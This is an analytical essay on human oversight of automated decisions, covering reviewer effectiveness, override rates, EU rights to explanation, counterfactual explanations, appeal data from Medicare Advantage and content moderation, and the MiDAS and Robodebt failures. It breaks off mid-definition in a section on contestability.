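Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat the better performer when that was the person and to fall short when that was the AI. Adding a reviewer to a system that is more accurate than the reviewer can therefore make decisions slightly worse on average. A person affected by a decision may still have good reasons to want a human to be responsible for it, so this isn't a decisive argument against review, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a reviewer will improve accuracy.

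### What makes a review effective

The difference between Allegheny County and the hiring experiments suggests that the reviewer's evidence matters most. The county's staff could compare the score with information from elsewhere. Participants in the CV experiments had only the CVs and a recommendation, and they could not have learned from the CVs that the recommendation was racially biased. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs can check its arithmetic but can't find out that the inputs are wrong. For the housing benefit claimant, independent evidence could be a recent payslip or a phone call to her. Deployers can also ask reviewers to record a provisional view before seeing the system's output, so that they have something to compare it with.

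The time a reviewer has for each case is easier to measure. ProPublica found in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 payment requests that they refused over two months. Cigna disputed the description and said the process sped up payment for routine care. The doctors had the authority and expertise to approve the requests, but no one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A council that gives a caseworker 120 refusals to check in an eight-hour day allows at most four minutes for each. That might be enough for a simple income test, but not if the caseworker has to phone the claimant.

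Extra work can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many offices similarly let reviewers approve with one click but require a written justification and a manager's signature for an override. A deployer can remove this imbalance by asking for a short reason for either decision.

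Even a supervisor with the authority to reverse a suspension has a strong reason not to if their own appraisal depends on closing cases quickly. Reviewers may also worry that they will be blamed for an override that turns out badly, when a bad approval would look like the system's mistake. According to SmarterArticles, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this position a "moral crumple zone" because that person takes the blame when the whole system fails. Managers can counter this by protecting staff who override in good faith.

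Reviewers seldom learn how their decisions turned out. A loan officer eventually hears about borrowers who default but never about rejected applicants who would have repaid. Without feedback, a reviewer can't tell whether a run of approvals reflects a good system or fading attention. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer of a fairly accurate system is in much the same position, because errors are rare. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners straight away whether they spotted them. A deployer could do the same with planted errors, provided it removed them before they affected anybody.

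All of this costs money and reduces the speed and savings per case that made automation attractive. A deployer might reasonably spend four minutes reviewing most refusals and an hour on those with the most at stake. If it can't afford a proper review even for those, it should admit that the decisions are automated and give people the protections that apply to automated decisions.

### Why a low override rate proves little

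Regulators and deployers often look at the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change before the outputs take effect. A rate of 2% could mean that the software is good, as the deployer may say, or that the reviewers are rubber-stamping, as a critic may say.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. Then:

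override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose two councils each process 10,000 claims. At the first, the system gets 200 wrong. Reviewers catch 180 of these and wrongly change 20 correct outputs, for 200 overrides in total. At the second, the system gets 2,000 wrong, and reviewers again catch 180 and wrongly change 20 correct outputs. Both councils report an override rate of 2%, although reviewers caught 90% of the errors at the first and 9% at the second.

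| | First council | Second council |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the system | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers catch | 180 (90%) | 180 (9%) |
| Correct outputs that reviewers change | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 1,840 |

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, since reviewers who distrust a good system will change many correct outputs. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake because staff could meet it by changing decisions at random.

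To tell the two councils apart, someone has to find out how many of the approved outputs were wrong. An auditor could take a random sample of 200 approved outputs and decide each case afresh, without seeing the system's answer. The auditor would probably find one wrong output or none at the first council, and about 37 at the second. The auditor would also need evidence from outside the system. An auditor who relied on the same outdated tax record would uphold the decision to refuse the claimant, just as the caseworker did, so the auditor should check the facts with the claimants for at least part of the sample.

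## What people are told about a decision and whether it helps them

The housing benefit claimant can correct the council only if she learns that it relied on an old earnings figure. EU law deals separately with telling people that a system was used, explaining the system's general logic and giving reasons for a particular decision. People can have a right to one of these without the others.

### Being told that a system was used

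Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions around the time they obtain the data. People are often told in a paragraph of a privacy notice, which they clicked past weeks before the decision. Neither article requires the organisation to mention the automated system again in a refusal letter. If a human really makes the final decision, the organisation may not have to mention the system at all.

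Article 26 of the AI Act would fill much of this gap. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. Article 50, which covers chatbots among other things, still took effect in August 2026. Job applicants therefore have a right to know if their interviewer is a chatbot, but not yet if a tool ranked their CV.

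People who are not told how a decision about them was made depend on luck to find out. Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder, applied for a supermarket job and was turned down after an online personality test. According to Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), he learned only from a friend who worked for the company that the test had ruled him out.

### The logic behind a refused phone contract

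The main question in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) was how much a company must disclose about how its system works. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and showed her a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

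An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment properly. The company gave CK nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, said she had been told enough. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who said CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

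In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the company's system is complicated. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

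The ruling largely settled an academic dispute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of an individual decision, since the phrase appears only in the preamble. The court derived the right from Article 15, which lets people request information about how an organisation uses their data. It reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

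The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling for someone in CK's position, because they require the company to explain any difference between her real assessment and the one she was shown. The court was also right that most people would get little from a formula, and a short explanation in plain language is easier to read. But such an explanation is also easier to get wrong or to fake, and the expert wanted the formula to check whether the company was telling the truth.

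The ruling also separates the explanation from the data, which people can access under a different part of Article 15 and check for errors. Anyone who asks for an explanation should therefore also ask for a copy of their data, including any score or profile the company has created.

### When the company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold details. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that makes this argument has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

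This compromise is fair in principle, because an authority can check a formula without publishing it. But it is slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for years. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. Under the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*), the affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental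 rights.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions | Decisions based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

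Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide it. It therefore adds most in cases like the European Commission's candidate-ranking tool, where a recruiter makes the final choice. A rejected candidate could ask what part the ranking played, which the GDPR might not let them do.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a federation of consumer groups, argues for a broad reading of the right, in which an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one. The proposals are sensible, but the Act's text does not clearly support all of them. An employer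 could describe a ranking's role and the main reasons for a rejection without saying how the developer tested the tool. Official guidance may settle some of this. In June 2026 IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

### Has the delay postponed Article 86?

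On paper, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has not been postponed. The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has no start date of its own, so it follows the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum confirms still stands.

Article 86 has probably been postponed in practice. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Section 1 rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027.

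The grace period for unchanged systems is a bigger obstacle, because it covers more than the postponed requirements. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of these systems from "this Regulation", apart from its list of banned practices. Deployers count as operators, so they are exempt from Article 86 too. Every Annex III system in use today was on the market before the December 2027 cutoff. On this reading, a candidate rejected now has no usable right under Article 86, and would not gain one later if the employer kept using the same tool unchanged. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even when they use old systems.

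A court could interpret the grace period more narrowly, for instance as covering only technical requirements. Until one does, people should rely on the GDPR, which the delay does not affect.

### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested that a company could tell CK how a change in her data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it, and work out what to change next time, without the company having to reveal its model.

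In slightly simplified notation, their method looks for the altered data *x′* that solves:

arg min over *x′*, max over *λ*, of: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

- *x* is the person's actual data, and *x′* is the altered version.
- *f* is the model, which stays fixed, so *f*(*x′*) is its output for the altered data.
- *y′* is the output the person wanted.
- *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
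- *λ* (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much reaching *y′* matters compared with staying close to *x*.
- "arg min" means the *x′* that makes the expression as small as possible. "Max over *λ*" means, in practice, that the program keeps raising *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*.

The first term punishes altered data that doesn't produce the wanted result, and the second punishes large changes. One of the distances they recommend is:

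*d*(*x*, *x′*) = the sum, over every feature *k*, of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the person's value for feature *k*, such as income, and *x′*ₖ is the altered value. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values in the data from the median value, so it measures how much the feature varies. Dividing by it makes changes in features with different units comparable.

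### A loan application five points short

Suppose a lender uses this rule, with income in thousands of euros and a pass mark of 60:

score = 2 × income − 15 × missed payments

An applicant has an income of 35 and one missed payment on file. Her score is 70 − 15 = 55, so the lender refuses her. She would have passed with an income of 37.5, because 75 − 15 = 60. She would also have passed with no missed payment, because her score would have been 70.

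Both statements are true, and the lender has to choose which to send. In the formula, let *f* be 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal, and let *y′* be 1. Both changes then produce the wanted result, so the choice depends on distance. Suppose that MAD is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments. The distance is 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 for changing her income and 1 / 1 = 1 for removing the missed payment, so the lender tells her about income. If the lender's customers had more similar incomes, with a MAD of 2, the distance for income would be 1.25, and the lender would tell her about the missed payment instead, even though her own file would be the same.

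The choice matters if the file contains a mistake. Suppose she really earns 38, which would give her a score of 61. Or suppose she has never missed a payment and the entry belongs to somebody else.

| What the lender sends her | Would she notice the wrong income? | Would she notice the wrong missed payment? |
|---|---|---|
| "You would have passed with an income of 37.5" | Yes | No |
| "You would have passed with no missed payment" | No | Yes |
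| A copy of the data it used | Yes | Yes |

Neither counterfactual shows her whether the rule is fair. Under this rule, one missed payment offsets 7,500 euros of income. Someone who earns 30,000 euros and has missed no payments passes with 60, while someone who earns 37,000 and has missed one fails with 59. To judge whether this is reasonable, she would need to know how often people in each position repay. She might also ask whether a payment she missed during a hospital stay four years ago should count as much as one missed last month.

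### Advice for next time and grounds for a challenge

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to get a better outcome from the system in future. It takes the original decision as given, while grounds for a challenge are reasons to think the decision was wrong and should be changed.

The loan applicant's two counterfactuals are useful for different things. She can act on the one about income by working more hours. The one about the missed payment is poor advice, because she can't go back and pay on time, but she needs it to dispute the record if the missed payment isn't hers. If she is told only about income, she may spend a year earning more to make up for somebody else's missed payment.

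In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) doubt that a single counterfactual can both advise people and help them challenge a decision. They note that characteristics a decision-maker isn't allowed to use, such as race and age, tend to be ones that people can't change, so good advice leaves them out. A person who challenges a decision as discriminatory may need that information.

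Counterfactuals have problems even as advice. Karimi and colleagues (2021) pointed out that they describe a different situation but not how to reach it, and that changing one thing often changes others. If the lender also counted years in the current job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid job could lose as many points as she gained. Karimi and colleagues proposed finding the least demanding action that works after accounting for such side effects, which requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) noted that the advice also assumes the rule will stay the same. An applicant who raises her income to 37,500 euros will still be refused if the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 65.

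### Explanation as a means of self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to care about both kinds of information. Her argument starts from informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to further those interests within an institution. People do this partly by planning around the rules and partly by holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. They can't do either without knowing the rules and how the institution applied them in their case. Employers, banks, welfare offices and other institutions have a lot of power over people who can't easily avoid them. Vredenburgh concludes that these people have a right to an explanation, as long as providing it isn't too burdensome.

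The argument fits CK's case well. She needed the reasons to plan, because she might want another phone contract, and to object, because the score she saw contradicted the refusal.

Critics accept that these interests matter but question whether explanations serve them. According to Huang and Grote's survey of the debate, some say the right requires software to be more open than society expects human officials to be. Others say ordinary people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use what they are told. Grote and a different co-author took this view in 2025 and suggested treating decision systems more like medicines, with independent bodies checking that they are safe.

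Independent testing would be better than individual explanations at finding a badly chosen rule. But it would not help the housing benefit claimant, because a system can pass every test and still be given an out-of-date tax record. She is the person most likely to spot that mistake, and she doesn't need statistics to do it. This seems a strong reason to keep some form of Vredenburgh's right to explanation, though the explanation may only need to show her the earnings figure.

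### How well counterfactuals support a challenge

Huang and Grote tested counterfactuals against several kinds of bad decision. They asked whether the information would be enough to justify a review, a lower standard than proving the decision wrong. They assumed a fully automated decision, since a human reviewer would add a second set of reasons to explain.

A statement such as "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough by itself to justify a review for discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to use it even if some smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview. But someone has to test for it, and changing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white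 man with the same CV. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from seven for three characteristics with one alternative each to 1,023 for ten.

The test can also give false reassurance. Many lenders and employers leave race out of their models, so changing it would not affect the result and the applicant would see nothing wrong. The model may still disadvantage people through their postcode, which Huang and Grote mention as a well-known stand-in for race in segregated areas.

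A model's rule can be reasonable in general but wrong for a particular person. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he is told that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. Being told about the role of his diet gives him good grounds to object if he knows how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, but many patients wouldn't know this.

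A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure is wrong. Only a counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, because she can work out her own ratio and compare. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should instead ask her to confirm that her record is correct, which is easier and more reliable.

A company may also choose a counterfactual that serves its own interests. A lender that suspects a fault in its records has a reason to tell applicants about their income instead. The CJEU's ruling does not clearly prevent this, since a national court might accept one accurate counterfactual as sufficient.

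Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions themselves. Behm could have asked whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview, and an applicant who suspected racial bias could have asked about that. Huang and Grote also propose providing caseworkers to help people choose their questions, because someone in Behm's position might not guess that the test mattered.

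This would take some control away from the company, but it has drawbacks. Caseworkers are expensive. Questions are limited because enough of them would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People could also learn to game the system, and Huang and Grote expect that better-off applicants would find this easier. A lender could reasonably offer the service for mortgages and not for phone contracts, though it could afford to send everyone a copy of their data.

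### Do explanations improve understanding?

Experiments suggest that good explanations help people understand a system. Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions, using different explanation screens. Some screens let participants change an applicant's details and see the result, and others showed the algorithm's inner workings. Both features improved scores on a test of understanding. The interactive version took longer but helped more, which gives some support to Huang and Grote's idea of letting people ask their own questions. Participants' trust did not depend on which screen they saw or how well they understood the algorithm.

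Explanations can also draw attention to unfair treatment. Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 160 people predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Some were told when a prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. These explanations were the most effective at making people see those cases as unfair, which supports Huang and Grote's view that the right counterfactual is powerful evidence. But the researchers made sure that people received this evidence, and an employer has little reason to do the same.

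In both studies, participants judged decisions about other people. Someone who has just lost an income may read a letter about the decision less calmly, but will know far more about the facts of their case.

### Trust without better judgement

One kind of explanation can also satisfy people more than another without helping them predict a system's decisions any better. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations, some saw causal ones (which gave the reason for a decision directly), and a control group saw none. People who saw counterfactuals made more accurate predictions than the control group, but did no better than those who saw causal explanations. They still found their explanations more satisfying and trusted them more than the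 causal group did. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which they preferred would pick counterfactuals without finding out which kind worked best.

An explanation may affect people's trust even if it contains no information. In a laboratory study with 30 participants, Eiband and colleagues (2019) compared a nutrition app that gave real explanations for its recommendations with versions that gave empty explanations or none. Empty and real explanations led to similar levels of trust. The sample is too small to prove much, but CK's experience shows why the result is worrying. She was told "We gave your data equal weighting," which sounds like an explanation but gave her almost no information.

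A deliberately misleading explanation is more dangerous. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then showed law students different explanations of it. Some explanations left out race and gender and cited related features such as postcode instead, but still closely matched the model's decisions. Students who saw these were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model as students who saw that it used race and gender. Despite their legal training, they could not tell from the explanation that something was missing. This is a good reason for the CJEU's rule that a regulator or court should see what the company wants to withhold.

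### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

More detail about a model can make its mistakes harder to see. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting the prices it would give. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

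People do much better when they check facts about their own lives. In a study that the US Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with the researchers' help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error. After they disputed the errors, credit agencies changed the reports of about 21% of all participants, and 13% saw their credit score change. For about 5%, the score rose enough to move them into a lower-risk band, which could mean a cheaper loan.

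These participants had someone to guide them, so people checking alone would probably find fewer errors. But the participants found errors that mattered without being told how the scoring model worked.

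## How people contest a decision

The housing benefit claimant who spots the old earnings figure still has to persuade someone to reverse the refusal. She can appeal, but few people do. In US private Medicare plans, where the data on appeals is unusually good, patients and doctors appeal just over one in ten refusals.

### Where people drop out

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons, Velloso and Miller in which people need notice of the decision, notice that they can contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and a review. The model ends with the review, but the claimant also needs the council to pay her, and other claimants need the council to fix the fault.

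The claimant first has to learn of the refusal and of her right to appeal. If the letter goes to an old address, she may miss the chance to appeal. She then needs a reason to think the decision is wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) lists several sources of error in government systems. The data about a person may be wrong, the software may not follow the law, or an official may misread what it recommends. Some tools also produce errors even when no one makes a mistake. The claimant can find a wrong earnings figure herself, but she would probably need a lawyer or an expert to find the other faults.

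Filing an appeal takes time and paperwork. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest cuts to their benefits. Many can't pay a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can take time away from work or caregiving.

The appeal then has to reach a reviewer with the authority, time and information to reverse the refusal. Landau and colleagues add that the agency must be able to reproduce the decision. If the council has updated its software since refusing the claimant and kept no record of the old version, the reviewer may be unable to find out what went wrong.

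Winning doesn't always repair the damage, since back payments won't help a tenant who has already lost her flat. The council may also correct one claimant's record but keep using the same out-of-date tax data for everyone else. Landau and colleagues want agencies to track the number and kind of challenges, because a high rate may mean that a system needs to be redesigned or withdrawn.

Losses at each step add up. Suppose a council wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people. Eighty read the refusal letter in time, half of those work out what is wrong, half of those appeal, and the reviewer reverses 80% of the refusals it reviews. Only 16 people get their benefits. The council's records show 20 appeals and 16 reversals, but nothing about the other 80 people.

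### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Doctors usually have to get the insurer's approval before providing costly treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures that insurers report to the government.

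In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. In a partial denial, an insurer might approve only 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, a share called the overturn rate.

Insurers report how many requests they denied and how many denials they reversed, but not whether software or a doctor made each decision. The figures are therefore evidence about how appeals work, but they can't show how accurate any AI system is.

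Multiplying 11.5% by 80.7% gives 9.3%, so insurers reversed about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so. Let *u* be the share of those unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, and every denial that survived an appeal was right, then:

error rate = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u*

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Share of all denials that were wrong | Number of wrong denials |
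|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 380,000 |
| 10% | 18% | 740,000 |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed denials | 81% | 3.3 million |

The true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 81%. A higher rate is possible in theory but unlikely, because people presumably appeal the denials that look most wrong.

Lawyers have mistaken an overturn rate for an error rate. In a class action filed in 2023, they accused the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to cut off nursing care. The figure comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the same complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

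An auditor can narrow the range by checking a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this with 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The office estimated in 2022 that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, near the bottom of the range. Patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019, so reversals came to about 6% of all denials. Wrong denials seem to have outnumbered reversals by about two to one.

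### Why insurers reverse so many denials

A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient still had to wait, but the doctor or the form may have caused the delay.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another explanation for high overturn rates. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse its denials when people do appeal. On this reading, a high overturn rate partly reflects insurers' wish to avoid outside review.

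Figures for 2025 fit this explanation. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials. The rate was 47% in private Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of those markets automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The markets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

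The 2024 figure of 80.7% covers all requests at all insurers, while the 2025 figure of 67% covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest, so the fall does not show that appeals became less successful. Insurers had to publish only percentages for 2025, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of all denials they reversed.

The inspector general's figures for patients leaving hospital show that an overturn rate gives little information on its own. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

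| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded far more often than those over long-term care hospitals, but fewer people appealed nursing facility denials, so insurers reversed a similar share of denials for both. The initial denial also delayed care by five to six days on average, and a successful appeal can't restore that time to someone recovering from a stroke.

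### Appeals against content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes appealing much easier. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, say whether it used automation, and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. It may not rely on automation alone to decide those complaints.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly two years, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. Platforms report billions of these decisions a year, so the appeal rate is well below the 11.5% in Medicare Advantage. Filing a complaint takes only a few clicks, but most people probably don't care enough about one deleted comment to do it.

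The lower overturn rate does not show that platforms make fewer mistakes than insurers. When complaining takes little effort, people with weak cases complain too, which lowers the rate. A doctor who has to assemble medical records for an appeal will mostly do so for patients with a good chance of winning. Platform users can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of the error rate of their automated moderation, and it would be useful to require the same of health insurers.

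### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. In some cases, it spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, which made it look as if they had been earning while out of work.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The state demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, long after the deadline.

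The state later reviewed the cases, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. Of 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made with no human involvement up to August 2015, 85% were wrong. The error rate was lower, at 44%, for another 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. Unlike the Medicare figures, these come from checking all the cases, so they don't depend on who appealed.

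When the state accuses someone of fraud, it normally has to prove that the person lied. MiDAS in effect reversed this by treating people who did not respond as guilty. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, seven years after it had stopped making fraud findings automatically.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, its welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing the annual income in their tax records by 26.

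Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden earnings while claiming.

The agency asked people to correct the figures with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier. If they couldn't, the agency relied on the average and demanded repayment. Australian law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but Robodebt left people to disprove it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports the view that whoever operates a system should have to show that its decision was fair and lawful. Robodebt is a good argument for this, because the agency could have asked employers for the payslips itself.

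Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in several later cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government did not challenge his rulings at a higher level, where the decisions would have been public, and it kept sending demands to other people. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case.

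By then the government had wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 750 million of it. It agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and paid 112 million in compensation under a settlement that the court approved in 2021. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million. Individual appeals had succeeded more than two years before the scheme ended, but the government had no duty to apply the rulings to everyone else with the same kind of debt.

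### Kaminski and Urban's case for a right to contest

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that people should have a right to contest AI decisions that seriously affect them, including those of private companies. US proposals at the time mostly relied on audits and impact assessments, which check a whole system and give the individual no part in the process. Kaminski and Urban thought an individual right would help correct mistakes, keep decisions consistent and make the results more legitimate.

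Audits and individual challenges catch different faults, so it makes sense to have both, even though companies automate decisions partly to avoid the cost of dealing with each case.

A right to contest a decision can mean very little by itself. Kaminski and Urban classify such rights in two ways. The law can fix details such as deadlines in advance, or leave them for companies and courts to work out. It can set out only a procedure, or also include specific grounds on which a person should win. Their four case studies roughly correspond to the four combinations.

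| | Procedure only | Procedure and specific grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | US rules on removing copyrighted material from websites | US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Details left open | The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU right to have search results about oneself removed |

How well a right to contest protects someone depends on its deadlines and on whether the decision is suspended in the meantime. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must reply within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount until then. Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline of its own for deciding a challenge and does not suspend the decision. A driver who contests a deactivation may therefore have less protection than a cardholder who disputes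 a charge.

### What evidence should be enough to change a decision

Article 22 also doesn't define a good challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to do so mathematically in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They hold decision-makers to their own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender is more likely to concede if its own rules favour the applicant.

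For a loan, their definitions work like this:

- *Y* is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Nobody can observe this when the lender decides.
- *x* is her true data, and *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with that data would repay.
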